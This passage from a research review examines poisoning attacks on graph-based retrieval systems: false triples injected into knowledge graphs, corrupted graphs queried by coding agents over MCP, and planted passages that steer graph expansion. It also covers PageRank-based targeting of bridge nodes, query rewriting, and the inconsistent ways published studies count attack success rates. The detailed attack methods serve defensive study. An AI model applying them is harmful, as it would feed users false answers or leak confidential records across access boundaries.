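| RoG | CWQ | 54.9 → 36.5 | 47.2 → 26.7 | 64.9 → 48.0 | 43.2 |
| GCR | WebQSP | 71.1 → 63.9 | 44.3 → 34.5 | 89.8 → 85.8 | 14.4 |
| GCR | CWQ | 52.3 → 46.9 | 36.8 → 31.4 | 62.5 → 57.5 | 19.1 |
| G-retriever | WebQSP | 52.4 → 46.3 | 31.9 → 25.9 | 72.4 → 67.4 | 15.0 |
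| SubgraphRAG | WebQSP | 66.9 → 50.2 | 51.3 → 27.5 | 80.3 → 76.0 | 18.9 |
| SubgraphRAG | CWQ | 49.7 → 41.8 | 41.6 → 32.9 | 56.6 → 50.9 | 29.0 |

Zhao and colleagues did not run G-retriever on CWQ because processing the data would have taken more than 100 hours. In their discussion, they say that SubgraphRAG's exact match fell by 65% and 34% in relative terms, but the relative drops calculated from their scores are 46% and 21%.

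The placement of the false triples mattered far more than their number. When Zhao and colleagues added 20 triples, each made by randomly replacing one end of a genuine triple, RoG's F1 on WebQSP fell only to 67.4, whereas the attack lowered it to 38.1. Allowing more than four triples per wrong answer made little difference.

Exact match overstates the damage the attack did. RoG's exact-match score on WebQSP fell by 81%, which Zhao and colleagues take to mean that the attack corrupted about 81% of the questions RoG had answered correctly. Yet 75.6% of its responses still contained a correct answer, down from 85.9%, because the attack mostly added wrong answers alongside a correct one. Under Zhao and colleagues' formal definition, the attacker succeeds only if the response omits the correct answer. The share of RoG's responses that did so rose by about 10 percentage points on WebQSP and 17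 on CWQ.

In one of their examples, the question asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government post. Before the attack, RoG followed her nationality to Chile and answered Spanish. After the attack, it retrieved seven paths, including one from Chile to Italian and one that made Bachelet a German national, and answered "Italian Language, German Language, French, Spanish Language". A country can have several languages, and a town can stand on two rivers. A model that finds both the Ash and the Lune therefore has no obvious reason to reject either, and an employee who gets both names can't tell which one is false.

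It is hard to draw conclusions about chain length from these tests because the results are not broken down by number of hops. Exact match fell by a larger proportion on WebQSP, which has shorter chains, than on CWQ for all three systems tested on both sets. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of CWQ, where the clean systems had less accuracy to lose. But GCR and SubgraphRAG listed a false answer first more often on CWQ than on WebQSP.

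### From retrieval to adoption

Zhao and colleagues also measured how often false triples entered the retrieved evidence and how often the answer then adopted them. The attack retrieved ratio is the share of questions for which the evidence includes false triples leading to one of the attacker's answers. The attack generated ratio is the share of those questions whose response gives such an answer. Multiplying the two gives the share of all attacked questions on which retrieved poison ends up in the response:

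$$\Pr(\text{retrieved and adopted})=\Pr(\text{retrieved})\times\Pr(\text{adopted}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

They report that the systems retrieved at least one false triple for over 90% of attacked questions. On CWQ, when SubgraphRAG retrieved a false triple, it adopted a false answer only about half the time. If its retrieval rate there was close to 90%, about 45% of its responses contained a false answer. False answers usually made up a large part of the responses that contained them.

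*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* later states the "half" result more generally. It cites a 2026 article in *Information Fusion* for the finding that systems retrieve false triples for most attacked questions but adopt them in only about half of the answers. That article has the same authors as *RAG Safety* and almost the same title, so it is probably the published version of the same study and not independent confirmation.

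The figure does not hold for every system. Zhao and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank, which gives a response 1 point if its first answer is false, ½ if the first false answer comes second, and 0 if it contains none. This average cannot exceed the share of responses that contain a false answer. RoG scored 56.3% on WebQSP, so at least 56% of its responses contained one. GCR scored 18.1% there and G-retriever 16.6%, which suggests they adopted false answers less often, although the scores alone do not show how much of the difference arose during retrieval.

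GCR's resistance is the most interesting result for defenders. It lost about 10% of its F1 on each dataset, while RoG lost 46% on WebQSP and 34% on CWQ. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GCR benefits from using its graph-trained model only to propose candidate answers. Unlike RoG, GCR leaves the final choice to a second, general-purpose model (GPT-3.5 in these tests), which can use its own knowledge to reject implausible candidates.

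However, a general-purpose model at the end is not enough. When Zhao and colleagues gave RoG's retrieved paths to GPT-3.5, F1 still fell by 36%, from 56.5 to 36.2. With GPT-4, it fell by 39%. Much of GCR's advantage therefore probably comes from its first model, which narrows a large set of paths to a few candidates. GCR also restricts that model to paths that exist in the graph, but this cannot filter out the poison because the false triples are in the graph too.

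The attack may also have suited RoG particularly well, because the attacker predicted relation paths with the same fine-tuned model that RoG uses to plan its searches. This put the false triples on paths RoG was likely to follow. GCR chooses among paths with its own model, and an attacker who planned with that model might do better against GCR. GCR's lead over RoG could therefore partly reflect the attacker's choice of model.

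None of the four systems uses both passages and triples. In a hybrid pipeline, vector search could find a genuine local guide that contradicts the false triple about Dunmere. These tests do not show how a model would resolve that conflict.

### Agents that query a corrupted graph

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied programmers' AI agents that choose their own queries to a knowledge graph. The graph describes a large body of software in about 42 million nodes, and the agents query it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. An agent sends a structured database query and reasons from the rows returned. An attacker only has to change the contents of the database, because retrieval doesn't depend on a similarity ranking. The tool's shared login let any authenticated user make such changes.

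The researchers designed six scenarios and compared models on four of them. "Accepted" means that the model's response trusted the false data.

| Scenario | Change to the graph | False conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package version | 3 nodes added | An attacker's package is the latest version | 100% (nine models, 30 trials each) |
| Hidden dependency | 3 nodes added | A malicious library is a legitimate dependency | Not compared |
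| Security check | 3 nodes added | The code blocks SQL injection | 100% (nine models, 30 trials each) |
| Event logging | 4 nodes added | Staff monitor security events that really go to the attacker | Not compared |
| Code patterns | 6 nodes added | Insecure code is the established pattern | 0–20% (three models, 10 trials each) |
| Altered properties | 1 node modified | Developers have fixed an SQL injection flaw | 100% (three models, 10 trials each) |

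The security-check scenario is a small multi-hop problem. In an SQL injection attack, a database runs a user's text as a command, and programs prevent this partly by cleaning the text first. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added a chain of three functions that in turn receive a request, clean the text and query the database. The cleaning function does not exist in the real code. Before the change, an agent found no record of the first function and replied that it could not confirm any cleaning. Afterwards, it followed the false chain and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control.

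In the main test, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google called a tool that returned this false chain. The models accepted the claim in 269 of 270 trials, and the other trial timed out. The 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate was 88.4% to 100% for each model except Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the timeout and an interval of 88.1% to 100%. These figures include six responses in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim but added caveats. Strict scoring does not count these as acceptances, which lowers that model's rate to 80%, with an interval of 61.4% to 92.3%. A repeat of the test with a live poisoned database gave the same strict rates.

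The intervals measure how consistently each model answered one directed question about one false chain. They do not cover variation between questions, which a test on 30 different questions would measure.

The wording of the question had a large effect. The main test asked directly whether the code mitigated SQL injection. When the researchers instead asked for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most multi-hop questions ask for a specific fact, so they are more like the direct question.

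Acceptance also depended on how plausible the content was. No model accepted a cleaning function with a suspicious name. Acceptance was 15% to 32% across three models when the name was reasonable but there were other warning signs, such as the wrong file extension. It rose to 100% with correct naming and a reference to a recognised security standard. Similarly, the rates for the insecure code patterns were low because the models recognised the code as bad practice, not because they had checked where the data came from.

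GPT-5.1 accepted the false chain in every trial when it arrived as a tool result, but in none when the same information appeared as text in the user's message. Even as text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in 96.7% of trials and GPT-4o in 100%. A hybrid pipeline that pastes retrieved triples into a prompt is closer to the text condition, so the 100% rates for tool use may overstate the risk for some models.

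The false chain also had no true chain to compete with, which helps explain why acceptance was so much higher than in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The package scenario did include the genuine package, but the false one had a higher version number, so it benefited from appearing more recent, as in CorruptRAG and GragPoison.

When the agents could also search the source code, which showed that the cleaning function did not exist, they accepted the graph's claim in only 2 of 28 valid trials across three models. Weaker counter-evidence did not have this effect. In another test, programmers' task records did not mention the function, and the agent explained this by saying that such records do not cover every code change. For the Kestrel question, a passage that places Dunmere on the Ash should therefore help more than the absence of passages mentioning the Lune.

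### False triples and longer chains

*Making Theft Useless* tests the effect of false triples separately on one-, two- and three-hop questions. In its method, AURA, the owner of a private graph adds the false triples and marks every node and edge with an encrypted tag. The owner's system uses a key to remove the false items before they reach the language model, but a thief's system cannot distinguish them from the real ones.

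AURA first looks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge, known as a minimum vertex cover. In the Kestrel chain, the two bridge entities, Orrin Works and Dunmere, together touch all three edges. AURA then generates two kinds of candidates for each selected node. A link-prediction model, the kind of embedding model that early poisoning attacks targeted, suggests false edges that fit the structure of the graph. A language model invents entities that resemble the selected node, and AURA gives each one a copy of that node's relations.

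AURA then tests each candidate *c* on a set of questions. If *S*(*q*, *G*) is the system's answer to question *q* from graph *G*, and *E* turns an answer into a vector, the candidate's score for that question is

$$\mathrm{SDS}(c,q)=\big\lVert E\big(S(q,G\cup\{c\})\big)-E\big(S(q,G)\big)\big\rVert_2$$

The owner keeps the candidate that changes the answers most on average. When candidates were chosen at random instead, the system still retrieved false material for every question, but the harm was 10% to 15% lower. Adding up to four candidates per node, instead of one, increased the harm only slightly.

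The harm score is the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. Across four datasets and four language models, it ranged from 94.3% to 95.6%. On MetaQA, a set of questions about films, it was 94.7% for one-hop questions, 95.1% for two-hop and 95.8% for three-hop. *Making Theft Useless* attributes the rise to longer paths, which are more likely to include a false triple.

That explanation would predict a much larger rise if each hop carried its own separate risk. If a false triple derails each hop with probability *h*, and the hops are independent, the harm over *n* hops is

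$$1-(1-h)^n$$

With *h* = 0.947, this gives 99.7% for two hops and 99.99% for three. The actual scores are well below this, so a model that is not misled by the poison at one hop seems likely to avoid being misled at the next. Longer chains gave no protection in this test, but they raised the attack's success rate very little, since it already succeeded on nearly every one-hop question.

AURA's scores were also measured with far more false triples than an outside attacker could normally add. The owner added 252,145 to the MetaQA graph, and the retriever returned everything connected to the question's entity, without a top-*k* limit. A few triples aimed at one question might not affect every hop of a long chain.

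Some answers stayed correct because the model had learned the fact in training. When the evidence contained two release years for a film, the model sometimes gave the true one, even though its instructions limited it to the retrieved material. *Making Theft Useless* predicts that this will happen less often with private graphs, whose contents were not in the model's training data.

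## How a poisoned starting point spreads through graph expansion

An attacker without write access to the graph can still influence which part of it reaches the model. In a hybrid pipeline, the passages that vector search returns become the starting points for graph expansion, so a planted passage that ranks highly helps determine which entities the system explores.

Graph expansion makes the attacker's task easier. In Zou and colleagues' attack on plain RAG, each poison passage had to both rank highly and lead the model to the attacker's answer. With graph expansion, different passages can meet these two requirements. Suppose one passage falsely places Orrin Works in Calder Bay but matches the Kestrel question too poorly for vector search to find it. The genuine product sheet ranks highly and mentions Orrin Works, so the expansion can follow that name to the false passage.

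### Four ways to exploit the link

Thornton describes four injection methods that exploit this step. They are designed to pull other departments' confidential records into a user's context, but each could also help an attacker spread false claims.

Seed steering targets the vector search. The attacker writes roughly ten passages that resemble a family of likely questions, and each passage names two entities close to the target records. In the Kestrel example, general passages about pumps that also mention Calder Bay would start an expansion at Calder Bay.

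Entity anchoring focuses on the links instead. Each passage names the target entity several times, along with two related entities, so that the indexing software connects the passage to that part of the graph. If the system then retrieves the passage for any question, even by chance, the expansion moves towards the target.

The attacker crowds a neighbourhood by adding 20 passages, each of which mentions the same entity with a different neighbour. An expansion that reaches the entity can then collect far more material. Thornton's pipeline does not rank nodes by their number of links, so crowding does not move any of this material up the ranking.

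The last method links two groups of documents. The attacker writes 15 passages that mention entities from both groups together, so the extraction software creates an edge between them. For example, a few passages that discuss Orrin Works alongside Orrin Marine, the unrelated firm in Calder Bay, could connect the pump maker to the wrong town.

### How far the expansion reached

Thornton tested the pipeline on an invented company with four departments, on emails from the energy company Enron, and on annual reports from EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings. An item counted as unauthorised if it belonged to another department or was too sensitive for the user. The table gives results for ordinary questions, with no injected passages.

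| Collection | Size | Graph nodes | Questions with unauthorised content | Unauthorised items per question | Total items per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company | 1,000 documents | 2,785 | 334 of 350 (95.4%) | 16.0 | 110 |
| Enron | 50,000 emails | 376,000 | 139 of 200 (69.5%) | 7.1 | 45 |
| EDGAR | 887 report sections | 19,527 | 17 of 200 (8.5%) | 0.4 | 39 |

Thornton asked another 150 questions about the invented company, designed to reach other departments' records, and 94.7% of them returned unauthorised content. Vector search alone returned none in any collection because the vector database filtered out other departments' passages, while the graph expansion had no such filter. Adding an authorisation check at each hop removed the leakage.

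All the unauthorised content was exactly two hops from a seed passage. The first hop goes from the passage to an entity it mentions, and the second from that entity to another passage that mentions it. For the Kestrel question, the expansion could go from the product sheet to Orrin Works and then to any passage, genuine or false, that names the company.

This layout favours a poison passage that contains the whole false chain. Such a passage is one step from Orrin Works, while the genuine local guide is two or three steps away, depending on whether the graph has direct edges between entities. A system that starts with the nearest nodes will therefore reach the poison passage first.

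In 52% of the ordinary questions that leaked, the path went through dates, sums of money and generic terms that the name-recognition software had turned into nodes, rather than through any of the shared people, suppliers, projects or other entities that Thornton had identified as bridges. When the company was regenerated without any deliberately shared entities, 93% of questions still leaked. An attacker's passage could connect to unrelated questions in the same accidental way.

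Thornton then tried 27 combinations of depth, branching limit and total node limit, with 100 questions for each. A depth of 1 prevented all leakage, as did a total limit of 25 nodes. With a depth of at least 2, leakage occurred on about 66% of questions with a limit of 50 nodes and about 93% with a limit of 100. The branching limit made no difference.

Using these limits to defend against poison would also remove correct evidence. The supplier directory, which correctly places Orrin Works in Dunmere, is also two hops from the product sheet. A depth of 1 would exclude it along with the false passages, leaving the system with little more than its vector search results.

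### Why the four attacks gave the same result

Each of the four attacks produced unauthorised content for all ten of its test questions, with about 20.5 unauthorised items per question. Thornton attributes the identical figures to the limit of 100 nodes. Once the expansion reaches that limit, a more elaborate attack cannot make it collect more.

The limit is probably only part of the explanation, because it caps the total number of nodes but the unauthorised share can still vary. In other tests on the invented company with the same limit, the average ranged from 7.8 to 34.5 unauthorised items. The injected passages may have had little influence on which nodes were included. Thornton reports that the attacks created at most six links between passages and entities, in a graph with 15,514 edges.

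The experiment provides little evidence that injection made leaks more likely. Questions of this type already leaked 94.7% of the time without injection. At that rate, ten out of ten would leak by chance in about 58% of tests.

### Unauthorised content is not a false answer

Thornton measured whether confidential material entered the context, not whether poison caused false answers. The injected passages did not count as unauthorised, because they came from the user's own department and carried a public label. The results therefore also do not show how often the attacker's text reached the model.

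They do show that graph expansion can follow a shared name to passages that vector search did not return, without further checking their relevance. Poisoned passages can enter the context the same way. Their effect on the answer depends on what else is in the context and how the model handles conflicts between passages.

A separate test examined answers to questions with known leakage. Entity contamination reflects how much the answers used leaked names, and factual contamination reflects how much they reproduced leaked facts.

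| Collection | Model | Entity contamination | Factual contamination | Refusal rate | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company | GPT-4o | 7.7% | 5.0% | 80.0% | 10 |
| Invented company | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 64 |
| Invented company | DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 134 |
| Enron | GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 181 |
| Enron | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 40 |
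| Enron | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 101 |
| EDGAR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 53 |
| EDGAR | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 139 |

Factual contamination was low throughout, but this is only weak evidence of resistance to poisoning, because the leaked records were not written to answer the questions, whereas an attacker would write a false passage to do so. The comparison between models is also uncertain because GPT-4o answered only ten questions and judged its own answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged all the other answers, including its own.

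*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested graph poisoning directly and found a much larger effect. Of 429 responses, 428 cited at least one injected passage. The poisoning disrupted about half of the answers, but only 17% to 18% gave the attacker's chosen value.

### A crowded neighbourhood in numbers

A simple calculation shows what crowding could do to a pipeline that selects neighbours at random. Suppose *g* genuine passages and *f* false ones mention an entity, and the expansion takes *m* of them, with an equal chance for each. The expected number of false passages is

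$$\mathbb{E}[F]=m\,\frac{f}{g+f}$$

If Orrin Works has 10 genuine and 20 false neighbouring passages and the expansion takes 10, then on average 10 × 20/30, or about 6.7, of those taken are false and the other 3.3 are genuine.

The loss of genuine evidence may matter more than the false majority. Before the attack, the expansion would have selected all ten genuine passages, including the directory entry that lists Orrin Works in Dunmere. After the attack, that entry has a one in three chance of being selected. In the other two thirds of cases, it reaches the model only if vector search has already found it.

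A single false passage is likely to be selected when an entity has few neighbours. With 10 genuine passages and 1 false one, the chance is 10 in 11, or about 91%. If Orrin Works had 1,000 genuine passages and 20 false ones, only 0.2 false passages would be selected on average. But the directory entry would then have only a 1% chance of selection, so random choice is useless for well-connected entities even without an attack.

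Thornton's pipeline sorts nodes by their distance from the seeds and stops at the limit, with no rule for ordering nodes at the same distance. Because this selection is not random, the calculation illustrates the risk of crowding but does not predict how the pipeline would behave.

Systems also differ in how far they expand. LightRAG returns only the immediate neighbours of each entity it matches, according to *Query-Aware Spreading Activation for Multi-Hop Retrieval over Knowledge Graphs* (2026), although the evidence is often two or three hops away. It could therefore retrieve poison attached directly to a matched entity while missing part of the genuine evidence chain.

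### Personalized PageRank

Breadth-first expansion, the method described so far, treats every node within the permitted depth as a candidate. Personalized PageRank instead scores each node by how often a random walker from the seeds visits it. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) writes the update as

$$\mathbf{v}^{(k+1)}=(1-d)\,\mathbf{e}_s+d\,\mathbf{v}^{(k)}\mathbf{T}$$

Here **v**⁽ᵏ⁾ lists the probability of finding the walker at each node after *k* steps, and **e**ₛ spreads the starting probability over the seeds. The matrix **T** gives the probability of moving from each node to each of its neighbours. The walker continues along an edge with probability *d* and returns to a seed with probability 1 − *d*. After enough steps the probabilities settle and become the nodes' scores.

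*HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) sets *d* to 0.5. The system extracts the names from a question, matches each one to the most similar node in the graph and uses those nodes as seeds. Seeds that appear in fewer passages receive more weight. The system scores a passage by adding up the scores of the names in it, counting each name every time it appears. Compared with the vector retriever alone, HippoRAG raised the share of supporting passages found in the top five from 68.2% to 89.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 49.2% to 51.9% on MuSiQue.

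The Kestrel graph is small enough to solve exactly. The solution assumes that the walker can follow edges in both directions, that all edges have equal weight and that the Kestrel pump is the only seed.

| Node | Score in the clean graph | Score with the false branch added |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel pump | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| Orrin Works | 31.1% | 30.4% |
| Dunmere | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| River Ash | 2.2% | 1.4% |
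| Calder Bay | not linked | 5.8% |
| River Lune | not linked | 1.4% |

The calculation does not account for which edge is true. The false branch has the same shape as the true one, so the two towns tie and the two rivers tie.

The passage scores favour the attacker more clearly. The genuine local guide names Dunmere and the River Ash, which gives it a score of about 0.07. A false passage that names the pump, Orrin Works, Calder Bay and the River Lune once each has a score of about 0.93, higher than even the product sheet's 0.86. Most of its score comes from the names nearest the start of the chain. AuthChain's passages already include such names. HippoRAG 2 treats passages as nodes, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but a passage linked to several high-scoring names still receives probability from each of them.

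Personalized PageRank does not prevent crowding either. If 20 false neighbours join 10 genuine ones, each genuine neighbour's share of the probability leaving the entity falls from a tenth to a thirtieth. The false neighbours receive two thirds, the same proportion as in the random selection above. A genuine neighbour can still stand out if it has other links to the seeds, but the attacker can give false neighbours such links too.

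Tang and colleagues tested the PoisonedRAG attack on HotpotQA against three ways of selecting evidence. The attack lowered answer F1 by 3.3 to 4.2 points for the system from *Knowledge Graph-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation*, which expands the graph breadth-first and then reranks the passages. F1 fell by 13.4 points with Personalized PageRank and by 15.8 points with a community-based method. The reranker may explain much of this difference, so the result does not show that breadth-first expansion is safer in itself.

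### Finding the nodes that affect many questions

The score of a node under Personalized PageRank usually falls with its distance from the seeds. Park and colleagues use a simpler version of this idea to choose which nodes to attack. For a set of questions *X*, they calculate

$$\operatorname{Influence}(v)=\sum_{x\in X}\;\sum_{s\in \operatorname{Seeds}(x)}\lambda^{\operatorname{dist}(s,v)}$$

They set λ to 0.5 and ignore nodes more than four hops away. For the Kestrel question alone, the pump scores 1, Orrin Works 0.5, Dunmere 0.25 and the River Ash 0.125. A bridge entity close to the seeds of many questions has the highest total, so it is the most useful target.

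The attacker then changes stored edges, scores or summaries at the selected nodes, which requires write access to the finished index. Testing HippoRAG 2 on 2WikiMultihopQA, Park and colleagues altered 49 of 311,419 stored structures and reported an attack success rate of 94.4%. In the same test, PoisonedRAG scored 85.9% and GragPoison 87.2%.

They also claim that each change affected as many as 6.00 questions. Their counts are hard to reconcile with the test set. On HotpotQA, for example, 330 changes affecting 5.80 questions each would total 1,914 questions, but the test contained only 1,000, so some questions must have been counted more than once.

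### Moving the seeds through the question

An attacker can also redirect the expansion by changing the question, for example through a compromised program that rewrites users' queries. The system then starts in the wrong place or follows the wrong path, even though the attacker has added no false evidence. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) found that HippoRAG can fail this way without an attacker, when it extracts only one of two names that a question requires.

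GraphRAG-LTM, the method of Tang and colleagues, searches for word changes that push the original seed passages down the ranking. If *r*ᵢ is the original rank of passage *i* and *r*ᵢ′ its rank after the change, the version that sees only rankings minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\,\max(K-r_i'+1,\,0),\qquad w_i=\frac{2^{K-r_i+1}-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}(2^{K-j+1}-1)}$$

A passage contributes nothing once it drops out of the top *K*. With *K* = 10, the first passage has about half of the total weight and the second about a quarter, so the attack concentrates on removing the best evidence. It may change up to five words of the question, as long as the new question stays similar enough to the original. For the Kestrel question, replacing "Kestrel" with the name of another falcon could be enough to push the product sheet out of the top *K*.

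The altered wording probably confused the answering model directly, as well as harming retrieval. Averaged over three datasets and three retrievers, attacks with access only to the rankings cut the answer score by more than a third, but retrieval F1, which measures whether the system found the right supporting sentences, fell only from 36.6 to 33.2. Attacks with access to the retriever's gradients lowered the answer score further but reduced retrieval F1 by only another 0.4 points.

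Deleting connecting triples harmed retrieval much more when the attacker had also changed the question. On HotpotQA, Tang and colleagues removed 5% of the triples in the graph assembled for each question, starting with those that joined different documents. Alone, this lowered retrieval F1 from 38.3 to 37.0. After the attacker had changed the question using rankings, it lowered F1 from 37.9 to 31.3. The researchers suggest that graph expansion can recover evidence after a small shift in the seeds, and that removing the connecting triples blocks this recovery. If so, graph expansion can compensate for a poor vector search as well as spread poison.

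### When the answer is in the graph but the system misses it

In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) traced reworded questions through GNN-RAG, a KG-RAG system that uses a neural network to search a small graph assembled for each question. One attack restructured the question, for example by reversing the order of the hops, and the other replaced the words for a relation with synonyms. Kumar and Mishra checked against Freebase that the correct answer had not changed.

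Restructuring the questions reduced accuracy on Complex WebQuestions from 52.9% to 0.68%, and using synonyms reduced it to 20.3%. The system found correct seeds almost as often as before, so entity linking was not responsible. The system answered only 24 of the 3,531 restructured questions correctly, although its graphs contained the correct answer for 2,612 of them.

To locate the failure, Kumar and Mishra gave the system the restructured question with the graph assembled for the original one. Accuracy returned to 52.76%. They therefore attribute 52.08 points of the 52.22-point drop to the construction of the small graph. In their account, Personalized PageRank remained tied to the original reasoning path, and its cutoff removed intermediate facts needed for the restructured question.

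That explanation does not fit the control test well. The graph that restored accuracy was also built for the original question, so dependence on the original path should have hurt it too. Kumar and Mishra also report that graphs built from known correct entities shared very few triples with graphs built from the automatic linker's entities (Jaccard similarity of 0.041). Some of the apparent damage may therefore come from comparing two different ways of building the graph. The evidence that the failure occurs at this stage is stronger than the evidence that rewording alone causes it.

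Like a correct answer, a false river in the retrieved graph may have no effect if no plausible path connects it to the Kestrel pump. This is consistent with the results for GragPoison, whose supporting relations contributed more than extra copies of the false claim did.

Other retrieval methods held up better against restructured questions. EPR-KGQA, which searches for patterns of facts in one pass, still answered 59.2% of Complex WebQuestions correctly. On the simpler MetaQA questions, GNN-RAG used ordinary neighbourhood expansion and lost only 6.9 points. Neighbourhood expansion depends on the seeds, not the rest of the wording, so restructuring a question has little effect on what it collects. It does not similarly protect against false passages attached to those seeds.

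## How often the attacks succeed and why the published rates disagree

PoisonedRAG, whose false passages begin with a copy of the question, succeeded on 99% of HotpotQA questions in one of Zou and colleagues' tests. The same kind of attack succeeded on 22% of questions when Yingyan He used it on LightRAG in a master's thesis dated November 2026, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*. The two tests used different systems, documents, questions, answering models and rules for counting a success.

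### One set of answers, several success rates

Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions. The system answers 40 correctly, gives the attacker's answer to 25, gives some other wrong answer to 20 and refuses to answer 15. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. The untargeted ASR is 45% if a refusal counts as a failed attack and 60% if it counts as a success. A researcher who leaves refusals out of the total would report a targeted rate of 25 out of 85, or 29%.

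The untargeted formula that Liang and colleagues use would count a refusal as a successful attack. This matters in practice because Microsoft GraphRAG's default prompt instructs the model to say when it doesn't know an answer. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, avoid the ambiguity by measuring correct answers, manipulated answers and refusals separately.

The text-matching rule can also change the figure. If 5 of the 40 correct responses mention the attacker's answer only to reject it, substring matching, the usual rule for passage attacks, counts those responses as successes and gives a targeted ASR of 30%. If instead 5 of the attacker's 25 successes also mention the correct answer, perhaps as outdated information, a rule that requires the correct answer to be absent gives 20%.

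None of these rates measures how much harm the attack did, because that depends on how accurate the system was beforehand. If the clean system answered 90 of the 100 questions correctly, the error rate rose by 50 percentage points, from 10% to 60%, counting refusals as errors. If it answered only 55 correctly, the error rate rose by 15 points, from 45% to 60%. If no wrong answer became right, the attack spoiled 56% of the previously correct answers in the first case and 27% in the second.

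### The main attacks side by side

The table gives a headline result for each of the main attacks, all on systems without added defences.

| Attack | System and answering model | Questions | Attacker's access | Budget | What counts as a success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Plain RAG, PaLM 2 | HotpotQA | Adds documents | 5 passages per question | Attacker's answer appears in the response | 99% |
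| AuthChain | Plain RAG, GPT-4o | HotpotQA | Adds documents | 1 passage per question | Attacker's answer appears in the response | 88% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Plain RAG, eight models | HotpotQA, answered correctly before | Adds documents | 1 passage per question | Attacker's answer appears in the response | 49–91% |
| DenialRAG | Plain RAG, eight models | HotpotQA, answered correctly before | Adds documents | 1 passage per question | Attacker's answer appears in the response | 44–94% |
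| GragPoison | Microsoft GraphRAG, GPT-4o-mini | MuSiQue | Adds documents | 122 tokens per question | Any answer but the correct one | 89% |
| KEPo | nano-GraphRAG, local search | MuSiQue, novels, cancer guidelines | Adds documents, queries the system | 1 passage per question | A model judges that the response supports the attacker's answer without conflict | 72% |
| TKPA | Graph built from text | 20–30 questions on one text | Edits documents | 155 words on average | The intended false answer | 93% |
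| LogicPoison | Microsoft GraphRAG, GPT-4o-mini | MuSiQue | Edits the whole collection | Top 5% of names, plus names from the questions | Correct answer missing from the response | 91% |
| False triples | RoG, with its own fine-tuned model | WebQSP | Adds triples | Up to 20 triples per question | One of five false answers listed first | 43% |
| Changes to a finished index | HippoRAG 2 | 2WikiMultihopQA | Writes to the stored index | 49 altered structures | Correct before the attack, wrong after it | 94% |
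| Passage poisoning (thesis) | LightRAG, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | UK building rules | Adds documents | 5 passages per question | Attacker's value present, correct value absent, no refusal | 22% |
| Shared-relation poisoning (thesis) | LightRAG, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | UK building rules | Adds documents | 5 passages per question | Attacker's value present, correct value absent, no refusal | 15% |

Only a few of these rows can be ranked against each other. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested CorruptRAG-AK and DenialRAG with the same retriever and the same eight models, so those rates are comparable model by model. The two attacks in the thesis are also comparable because they were tested with the same questions, index, model, budget and scoring rule. PoisonedRAG and AuthChain share a dataset and a scoring rule, but the PoisonedRAG attacker planted five times as many passages.

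The rates for GragPoison and LogicPoison are hard to compare, even though both are untargeted rates for MuSiQue questions on Microsoft GraphRAG with GPT-4o-mini. GragPoison adds a few short texts, while LogicPoison renames people and places throughout the collection. The question sets also differ, because Liang and colleagues built their own multi-hop questions from MuSiQue's annotations. The comparison in *KEPo* is more useful for ranking attacks on text-built graphs, because it applies the same judging rule to every attack.

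The 43% for false triples understates how often the poison affected an answer, because RoG often listed a false answer after a true one.

### Errors before the attack

Only some of the untargeted results include a baseline. Zhao and colleagues report scores before and after their false-triple attack, and Wen and colleagues do the same for the edits that lower accuracy on all questions. Park and colleagues count only answers that changed from right to wrong.

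Liang and colleagues report a "clean accuracy" of 100%, meaning that key parts of the responses to questions the attacker did not target stayed the same after the attack. A question that the system answered wrongly both before and after the attack would still count towards the 100%, so the figure is not a baseline for accuracy. Their main results give no error rate for the target questions before the attack.

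On MuSiQue, GragPoison's false relation appeared in the system's reasoning in 91.9% of responses, slightly more than the ASR of 89.2%. Its rate was also slightly higher than the ASR on the geographic and medical questions, and equal to it on the cyber-security questions. Errors the system already made without the attack are therefore unlikely to account for most of GragPoison's success. There is no such check for PoisonedRAG's 57.6% on the same system, so an unknown part of that figure may come from questions that were too hard for the system anyway.

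A failed attack gives a rough baseline for judging LogicPoison. When Xiao and colleagues planted copies of the questions in the collection behind Microsoft GraphRAG, 15.6% of its answers on 2WikiMultihopQA were wrong. If the copies did not help the system answer correctly, its error rate without an attack was at most 15.6%. On that assumption, LogicPoison, with 95.6% wrong answers in the same test, raised the error rate by at least 80 percentage points.

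### A pre-registered test on building regulations

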